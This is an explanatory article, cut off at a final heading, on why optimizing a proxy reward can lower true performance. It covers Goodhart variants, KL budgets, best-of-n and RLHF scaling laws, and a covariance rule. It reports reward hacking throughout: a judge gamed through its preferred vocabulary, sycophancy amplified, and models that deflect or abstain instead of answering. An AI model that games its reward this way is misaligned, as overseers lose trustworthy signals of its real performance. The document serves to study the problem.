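# Why real performance falls instead of levelling off when a proxy is optimized hard

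## Proxies, true performance and the shapes the curve can take

AI developers rarely have a direct measure of what they want from a system. No program can compute how helpful an answer is, and asking people to judge every answer costs too much. Developers therefore optimize a proxy, which is a score that a computer can produce cheaply and that tends to rise when the real quality rises. The real quality is called the true reward. Researchers who need a number for it use a trusted stand-in, often called the gold reward, which they only measure and do not optimize.

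Optimizing a proxy usually improves true reward at first. With further optimization, the improvement often stops, and sometimes true reward then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Overoptimization resembles overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes the two. An overfitted model fails at the same task on fresh data, whereas an overoptimized model really has become better at earning a score that doesn't quite measure what people want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, count overfitting as one instance of the wider problem, with the score on the training set as the proxy. The label matters little, but the remedies differ.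 More prompts of the same kind help against overfitting but don't correct a wrong measure.

### How developers optimize a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, then samples one. This probability distribution is called the model's policy. The reference policy is the model's policy before optimization, typically after some training on human-written answers. Optimization shifts probability toward responses that score well on the proxy.

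In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses, over many pairs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each response a single score. The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (its internal parameters) to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most versions subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the reference policy.

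Direct preference training does not use a separate reward model. It trains directly on human comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. The preference labels are still a proxy.

When answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, a program can replace the reward model. It compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against a test suite. This is much more reliable than estimating human preferences, though code can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests omit.

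Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a model without changing its weights, then returns the one with the highest proxy score. This simple method can compete with training. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a best-of-64 version of WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web, outperformed the version that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning.

### How far the policy has moved

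To draw a curve of true reward against optimization, researchers need something for the horizontal axis. The usual choice is the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the reference policy π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ], averaging over responses y drawn from π.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical, because every ratio is then 1, and it grows as π favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. For example, suppose a developer draws responses from the reference policy until one falls in a chosen set, then returns that one. The KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the reference policy, so if that probability is one in a thousand, the divergence is about 6.9 nats.

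For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If we rank all possible responses from lowest to highest proxy score and write each rank as a number u between 0 and 1, then u is uniform under the reference policy. The largest of n uniform draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the largest of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Two samples give 0.19 nats, 64 give about 3.2, 1,000 give about 5.9 and 60,000 give about 10. Because the divergence grows only logarithmically with n, best-of-n needs a very large number of samples to apply a lot of optimization.

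Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same response twice. For n = 1,000, that means every response has a probability well below one in a million. Long free-form answers plausibly meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers do not.

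KL divergence is also a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for a comparable change in reward.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general worry predates machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) attributes this reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

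One slogan covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks lucky noise. In an auction where every bidder estimates what an item is worth, the winner tends to be someone who guessed too high.
- Extremal: the relation between proxy and goal held over the ordinary range and fails at the extremes. A wind gauge may read systematically low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
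- Causal: someone acts on the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises the measure of learning and teaches nobody anything.
- Adversarial: another party with its own aims exploits the proxy. In the (possibly legendary) story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a measure ceasing to track its goal. Both the teacher who changes grades and the cobra bounty fit this definition, but changing grades leaves learning where it was, while the bounty left more cobras than before. We therefore can't conclude from a Goodhart effect alone whether true reward stalls or drops.

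### The possible shapes

Plot true reward against the amount of optimization, with the proxy score rising throughout, and the curve can take several forms.

- Steady rise. True reward improves for as long as the proxy does. An imperfect proxy can manage this: Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the trivial case of a score that is always too high by the same constant. Every number is wrong and every ranking is right, so selection does no harm.
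- Plateau. True reward climbs, then stays near its peak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law: further optimization is useless but harmless.
- Rise then fall. True reward peaks and declines. This is overoptimization proper, and in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms the strong form of the law.
- Immediate fall. Any optimization at all makes things worse. Going from one sample to best-of-two lowers average true reward exactly when the proxy's ranking and true reward correlate negatively across the model's ordinary responses, so this shape points to a badly chosen score.

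Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, add a curve in which true reward falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking. They use the term "hacking threshold" for the amount of optimization at which true reward peaks.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which true quality levels off completely. True quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the proxy adds an independent, exponentially distributed error, so each further unit of error is rarer by the same factor. Only candidates whose score exceeds some threshold are accepted. Once the threshold is above 1, no candidate can pass on quality alone. Raising it further reduces every candidate's chance of passing by the same proportion, so the mix of qualities among those accepted does not change. If the average error is 0.1, their average true quality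 stays at about 0.9 however high the threshold goes.

The rising and the falling shape can both appear on a single task. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) plots accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, against the number of samples in best-of-n. Accuracy rises and then falls with standard scoring, but it keeps rising over the range tested when the scorer marks down unfamiliar-looking responses. The shape therefore depends on the scorer as well as the task and the model.

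Optimizing a wrong proxy does not always make true performance fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) drew random pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated environments such as grid mazes and optimized the proxies increasingly hard. True reward dropped from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often the drop happens in language models.

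The gap between proxy and true reward can widen without true performance falling. Wahi describes a production system in which one rewritten prompt raised the pass rate for the system's explanations, as judged by another model, from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at its real job, identifying defects, stayed the same, so the score had become nearly worthless as evidence of progress.

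### Below the peak, or below the start

Researchers measure the fall in true performance from one of two baselines. Karwowski and colleagues use the peak. Their "normalised drop height" is the best true reward reached during optimization minus the true reward at full optimization, on a scale where the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting model, or base policy. The proxy must correlate with true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and optimizing it counts as reward hacking only if the resulting policy is worse than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely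 while the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely. In the RLHF experiment, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the starting model scored 16.37. Unrestrained optimization of the proxy lowered the score to 9.16, while adding a well-tuned penalty on drift from the starting model raised it to 16.94.

The two baselines can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a model's true reward starts at 0, peaks at 1 and finishes at 0.4. The model has lost more than half of its gains, which Karwowski and colleagues would record as a drop. But it still beats the model it started from, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it hacking. The starting model is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to optimize at all. Explaining why gains reverse requires a comparison with the peak, so "decline" here means that true reward is below its peak, whether or not it is also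 below the start.

### Worse answers, rare answers, lost abilities

People also say that a model's capability has declined, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Best-of-n with a very large n and a flawed scorer may return dreadful answers, even though the model's weights haven't changed and it is as able as before. Only the choice of outputs has got worse, so switching off the selection restores the old performance. Measuring true reward on the returned answers detects the problem but can't identify its cause, because true reward would also drop if the model had lost the ability altogether.

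Training changes a model's weights, and this can make good answers rare without erasing them. Wahi points out that a standard language model gives some positive probability to every finite sequence of text, so the useful question is whether a good answer turns up within a realistic number of attempts. If a model solved a certain problem half the time before training and solves it 2% of the time afterward, a test with one attempt per problem shows a collapse. But with 100 independent attempts, the model succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 87%. The share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts is called pass@k, and comparing it at small and large k is the usual way to detect an ability that has become rare. Trying different prompts, or including a few worked examples in the prompt, can also reveal such an ability. Where an answer is easy to guess, though, a model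 can score well at large k by luck.

The remaining possibility is that the ability has gone from the weights. To show this, the model has to fail across many samples and varied prompts, and a little retraining has to bring the skill back no faster than it would teach a comparable model that never had it. Even then the conclusion is provisional. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem how to prove that a model lacks a capability without testing it on every possible input. Many before-and-after comparisons use benchmarks that allow one attempt under one prompt, and these cannot distinguish a lost ability from one the model rarely shows.

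### Why a reversal needs more than an imperfect proxy

An imperfect proxy is enough to explain why gains shrink. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. When the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average, so true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. With other kinds of noise, such as the exponential errors above, the gain falls to zero and true reward levels off.

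True performance can fall under best-of-n only if responses somewhere near the top of the proxy's ranking are worse on average than responses ranked below them. If average quality never dropped as the proxy score rose, drawing more samples could not lower true performance. Training can also cause a fall by damaging abilities that the proxy doesn't measure while improving the ones it does.

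## What gold-reward curves show

Some of the earliest evidence of overoptimization in language models came from people comparing summaries. Researchers later replaced the people with a large reward model, which made it practical to trace whole curves and fit formulas to them.

### Summaries judged by people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts, with tens of thousands of comparisons by paid labelers. To find out how hard they could optimize the reward model, the researchers trained a range of policies against an early version of it, varying the penalty on KL divergence from policy to policy. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors.

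Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked them less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The researchers also ran best-of-n, with up to 2,048 samples, against an older proxy called ROUGE, which measures how much of its wording a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under the learned reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a model trained only on human examples. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, agreement dropped to about 50%, no better than chance. This shows that a proxy with some use on ordinary outputs can become useless as the outputs improve.

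The method still worked despite the decline. People preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

### A reward model in place of the judges

Each point on a curve like this takes a great many human comparisons, because the differences between neighbouring points are small. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a synthetic version of the whole process. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred.

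The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each step), and scored the responses with the gold model. Under both methods, gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

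In this design, the gold model's labels are always consistent, so careless or inconsistent labelers can't explain the proxies' errors. The remaining explanations are that the proxies were smaller than the gold model and were trained on a limited number of comparisons.

### The two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference policy. For small changes KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so d behaves like a distance. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the average gold reward R, counted from the starting policy's average:

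- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α is the rate at which gold reward rises as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and β is how fast that rate falls.

Both formulas have a peak, where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain falls back to zero when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β, at e times the distance of the peak and e² ≈ 7.4 times its KL divergence.

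| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at | d = α/2β | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| No gain left at | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |
| KL there, relative to the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

With made-up coefficients of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 0.6 when d = 2, which is 4 nats, or about 148 samples per question. At 10 nats, or about 60,000 samples, it is still about 0.4, and the gain would vanish only at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. With a proxy this good, a developer who overdoes best-of-n wastes a lot of computing and loses part of the gain, but is unlikely to end up worse off than at the start.

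Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, gold reward peaks at about 55 nats and falls back to its starting value at about 403. Stiennon and colleagues trained one policy that reached 250 nats, so distances on this scale are achievable.

The position of the reinforcement-learning peak is also very sensitive to the coefficients, because it depends exponentially on α/β. If β were a tenth smaller in these examples, the best-of-n peak would move from 4 nats to 4.9, and the reinforcement-learning peak from 55 to 106. A small error in the fit could therefore lead a developer to stop optimizing far too early or far too late.

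Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment with 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. The researchers chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, and they note that it probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

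Neither formula can hold at the other end, since both have gold reward falling without limit. If responses have a maximum length, the number of possible responses is finite, and with enough samples best-of-n will practically always return the one with the highest proxy score. Drawing more samples can't push the average gold score below that response's gold score, so the curve has to flatten eventually, though perhaps at a very bad level.

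### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, real performance peaked later and higher. β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy size, so the benefit of a larger proxy showed up only in β. According to the formula, a smaller β with the same α moves the peak further out and raises it, provided α is larger than β.

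More comparison data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

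A proxy's accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't always show how much optimization it can withstand. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would be equally robust, and found weak evidence for this. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) later reported evidence from mathematics against this as a general rule. It studied verifiers, the programs or models that decide during training whether a model's answer matches the known one. Some verifiers that the researchers had trained for the job classified answers more accurately than off-the-shelf models, but policies learned to fool them more easily.

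A proxy's own score isn't a reliable guide to real performance either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models under best-of-n with up to 405 samples. The standard reward model scored its chosen responses higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model rated the standard model's choices lowest.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same. The more capable policy did not exploit the proxy's weaknesses any faster. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, however, and Gao and colleagues warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating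 its proxy might break the pattern.

### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally tidy rule for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from an idealized model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each response a suitable candidate with probability p. The developer has M comparisons to learn from and may move the policy by at most K nats. However the developer uses the data, the average gain over the reference policy is then at most

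σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

This formula has two ceilings. The first comes from the KL budget. A policy that has moved only K nats can't concentrate on responses that were initially extremely rare, and when rewards are normally distributed this limits the gain to σ√(2K). This limit also explains why gold reward at first rises roughly in proportion to √KL.

The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the developer can expect no more than average quality from it. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of those roughly 2pM candidates, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N).

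The data ceiling rises slowly because it grows with the square root of a logarithm. If one response in a hundred suits the prompt, the ceiling is about 3.9σ with 100,000 comparisons and about 4.5σ with a million, so ten times the data raises it by 14%. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. When the budgets are large, a policy that uses this ranking comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

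In this theory, if M stays fixed and K grows, the attainable gain rises as √K until K reaches about log(pM), then levels off. It doesn't fall, because the proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy's average score under that proxy therefore equals its expected average gold reward, so raising the first can't lower the second.

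A trained reward model offers no such guarantee. It gives definite scores to responses that the comparisons provide no information about, and some of those scores are far too high. Once the policy has made the improvements the data support, further optimization favours responses with inflated scores, and gold reward can drop. The data therefore limit how high the peak can be, while the fall comes from increasing KL beyond that limit using a proxy that is wrong about unfamiliar responses. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let K grow in line with log(pM). This gives a growth rate but not a specific value for K, because p is a stylized quantity that can't be read off a real dataset.

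They tested the data ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M.

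Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the two are hard to tell apart over this range of M. When the labels were free of noise, statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. The very slow rise of the peak with data is well supported, but the exact formula is less certain. The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

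The researchers located each peak using the gold score, which a developer who wants to use the law doesn't have. They also only selected or reweighted responses from the unchanged reference policy, and they leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

### Training on preferences directly

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct preference training can also be overoptimized, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data with three such methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to each pair of responses. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the penalty that keeps the policy near its reference. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often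 the model's summary beat the human-written one.

The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Policies with a loose penalty did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse over the rest of a single pass through it. A correction that discouraged long answers did not remove this pattern, so the models were not merely learning to be wordy.

Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The experiment confirms the rise and fall but doesn't show which formula is better.

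Model size mattered much more here. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly declined at all. This is compatible with Gao's result on policy size because in direct preference training the policy also serves as the reward model. Its preference between two responses is implicit in how much training has raised the probability of one relative to the other. A larger policy is therefore also a larger proxy, and performance also held up better with larger proxies in Gao's experiments.

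The decline also depends on the weight each example gets in training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used a gold reward model to judge outputs on the same summarization task. Its reweighted version of DPO stayed much closer to the reference policy under a weak penalty and avoided overoptimization.

### Later replications

Few later curves rest on human judgment. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that human evaluation is expensive and that people can't give numerical scores quickly enough to follow a training run. Its own more realistic experiment used GPT-4o in place of human judges.

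Not every replication finds a fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size, with a KL penalty, and measured quality as the average of two gold models. Gold reward rose and then levelled off, never dropping more than 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. Depending on the combination of policy and proxy, 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold reward. Best-of-n showed no fall either, up to 256 samples.

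These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty in most of their experiments, and found that adding one acted like stopping early. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the plateau to the penalty. In an exploratory run with a much looser penalty, the drop was 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 under the tightest penalties, though these are single runs. For best-of-n, 256 samples amount to a KL distance of about 4.5 nats, less than half the distance that Gao and colleagues covered.

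More data helped here too. At 64 samples, 42% of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain with proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, compared with 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

Other recent work does show the gold score falling. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubrics, lists of criteria a response should meet, and tested them on different questions from the same field. In medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

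Questions with known answers allow a stricter test, because no gold model has to judge the responses. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning questions with a proxy reward. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy did not rise across the three early checkpoints, so it either peaked before step 15 or never improved. The paper attributes the result to strategic abstention. If so, the model may still know the law it no longer applies.

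### What a gold score leaves out

A gold model also makes mistakes. One of the questions Gao and colleagues used was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 1,000, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a statement about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The gold model scored that statement 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

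Random errors of this kind largely cancel out over many questions, but systematic ones don't. The proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so it will tend to learn the gold model's biases too. If both overrate confident or long answers, for example, optimization that produces more of them will look like progress on the gold curve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. With human judges, true quality could therefore peak earlier than a gold curve suggests.

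Gold scores also measure how much a judge would like a response, not whether the model can do a task. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, gold reward on general prompts stayed on its plateau, but accuracy on 300 factual questions fell. One model answered 35% correctly before optimization, 30% after training against one proxy, and only 2% after training against another. In the last case, it left 98% of the questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

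So a gold curve can stay flat while the number of correct answers falls steeply. That fall doesn't prove that the model lost the information, because the researchers took only one response to each question, and a model that has learned to deflect questions may still be able to answer them.

### Why best-of-n rules out lost ability

Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights, so the fall in gold reward between 1,000 and 60,000 samples cannot be a loss of ability. Each extra sample is another chance to draw a good response, and it can only raise the pool's best gold score or leave it unchanged. The fall comes entirely from the proxy ranking worse responses above better ones.

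*From Curiosity to Caution* describes a wrong solution in its mathematics experiment that scored higher than 99.8% of all the responses. The solution was long, worked through many steps and did not follow the required answer format.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights, so the argument doesn't carry over directly, but there is some indirect evidence that training didn't also destroy much of the policy's ability. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL divergence, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human judges, who rated summaries from the two methods about equally good at the same average proxy score. If training had done such damage, we would expect reinforcement learning to do clearly worse than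 best-of-n in these comparisons.

This suggests that the fall in these experiments had mostly the same cause under both methods. The evidence isn't conclusive, because training may improve a policy in some ways while damaging it in others, and a gold score averaged over general prompts would barely change if the policy lost, for example, some skill at arithmetic. A more direct test would be to draw many responses from the overoptimized policy and pick the best using the gold model's scores. If these were as good as the best from the original policy, the overoptimized policy would still have the ability to produce good responses.

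## Selecting on the proxy's errors: when noise gives a plateau and when it gives a fall

Any proxy score can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Choosing responses with high U favours both high V and high X. The effect on true reward depends on how common very large errors are and on whether poor responses get larger errors than good ones.

### Normal noise slows the gain but can't reverse it

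Suppose that V and X are independent and both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that responses with a proxy score of s then have an average true reward of

E[V | U = s] = E[V] + (s − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The fraction at the end is true reward's share of the proxy's variance. It is one half when the variances are equal and one quarter when the error has three times the variance of true reward. Because the fraction doesn't depend on s, true reward rises linearly with the score.

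If V and X both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of 100 responses has an average proxy score of 3.5 and an average true reward of 1.8. For the best of 1,000, these averages are 4.6 and 2.3. Selecting on true reward would have given average true rewards of 2.5 and 3.2, so the noise reduces the gain, but true reward still increases with more samples.

This holds even if true reward isn't normal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that with independent normal errors of variance σ², average true reward rises with the score at a rate of Var(V | U = s)/σ². A variance can't be negative, so average true reward never falls as the score rises. They reach the same conclusion for all independent errors whose log density never curves upward, including exponential errors.

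Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline they observed to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

### The covariance rule

A simple rule covers errors of every kind. Take the reference policy and multiply each response's probability by e^(λ·U):

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(λ·U(y)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 this is the reference policy, and a larger λ means more optimization. The tilted policy is also the exact solution to RLHF with a KL penalty of strength 1/λ, so training approximates it when training works well.

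Average true reward under this policy is a ratio of two sums: π_ref·V·e^(λU) over all responses, divided by π_ref·e^(λU) over all responses. Differentiating with respect to λ puts an extra factor of U into each sum, and the quotient rule gives

d/dλ E_λ[V] = E_λ[V·U] − E_λ[V]·E_λ[U] = Cov_λ(V, U).

True reward rises while its covariance with the proxy is positive, stalls when the covariance is zero, and falls when it is negative. Substituting U for V shows that the proxy rises at the rate Var_λ(U), so it can't fall. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to derive its condition for the proxy to rise while true reward stalls or falls.

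The covariance is taken under the current policy, so a developer who checks the proxy against human judgments of ordinary responses learns the slope only at λ = 0.

The training run in *Better Call Reward* came close to the zero-covariance case. The proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored responses, while the true reward logged during training stayed around zero, as did the rolling correlation between the two.

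A related formula gives the total change since the start. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that

E_λ[V] − E_0[V] = Cov_0(V, e^(λU)) / Z(λ),

with the covariance taken under the reference policy. True reward is below its starting value exactly when this covariance is negative. Shapira and colleagues use the formula to study sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. Even if the reward model gives agreeing responses lower scores on average, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can dominate the covariance at large λ, and sycophancy then increases.

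The rule also applies to best-of-n. If u is a response's rank on the proxy, between 0 and 1, best-of-n multiplies the response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which equals n·e^((n−1)·log u). This is a tilted policy with log u in place of the proxy score and n − 1 in place of λ, so true reward peaks where its covariance with log u reaches zero.

### A worked example with three responses

Suppose the reference policy produces an ordinary response with probability 0.89, a good one with probability 0.10 and an exploit with probability 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, and their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 2. Before optimization, the proxy correlates fairly well with true reward, with a coefficient of 0.61.

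At λ = 1, the tilt multiplies the good response's weight by e and the exploit's by e². The three weights are then 0.89, 0.272 and 0.074, which add up to 1.236, so the average true reward is (0.272 − 0.074)/1.236 ≈ 0.16. The table also includes a harmless version of the exploit, with a true reward of 0.

| λ | Share of exploits | Average proxy score | True reward, harmful exploit | True reward, harmless exploit |
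|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 58% | 1.45 | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 82% | 1.80 | −0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 93% | 1.93 | −0.87 | 0.06 |

With the harmful exploit, true reward peaks at about 0.17 near λ = 1.3, when exploits make up only 9% of responses and the policy has moved a quarter of a nat. Up to that point, optimization mainly replaces ordinary responses with good ones, but by λ = 2 the gain in true reward is gone.

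With the harmless exploit, true reward climbs to about 0.35 near λ = 2.2 and then falls toward 0, ending below its starting value of 0.10. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the exploit becomes more likely only as other responses become less likely. Once ordinary responses are scarce, it mostly replaces good answers. True reward can therefore fall even when the proxy's top-ranked responses are mediocre rather than terrible, as long as they outrank the good ones.

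Best-of-n does much better with the same proxy. With the harmful exploit, its true reward peaks at about 0.55 with 16 or 17 samples, then falls back to its starting value by about 60 samples and to −0.27 at 100. The peak is higher because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, while the tilted policy also uses the size of their scores. The exploit scores twice as high as the good response, so multiplying the good response's weight by 10 multiplies the exploit's by 100.

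When a bad output scores only slightly higher on the proxy than the best one, it takes more optimization before real performance falls. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), three outputs have probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and proxy scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The rare output's proxy score is only 0.02 higher than the best output's. Tilting this policy raises average acceptability from 0.74 to a peak of 0.86 near λ = 29, and the rare output doesn't become more common than the best one until λ reaches about 160.

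### Independent errors with heavier tails

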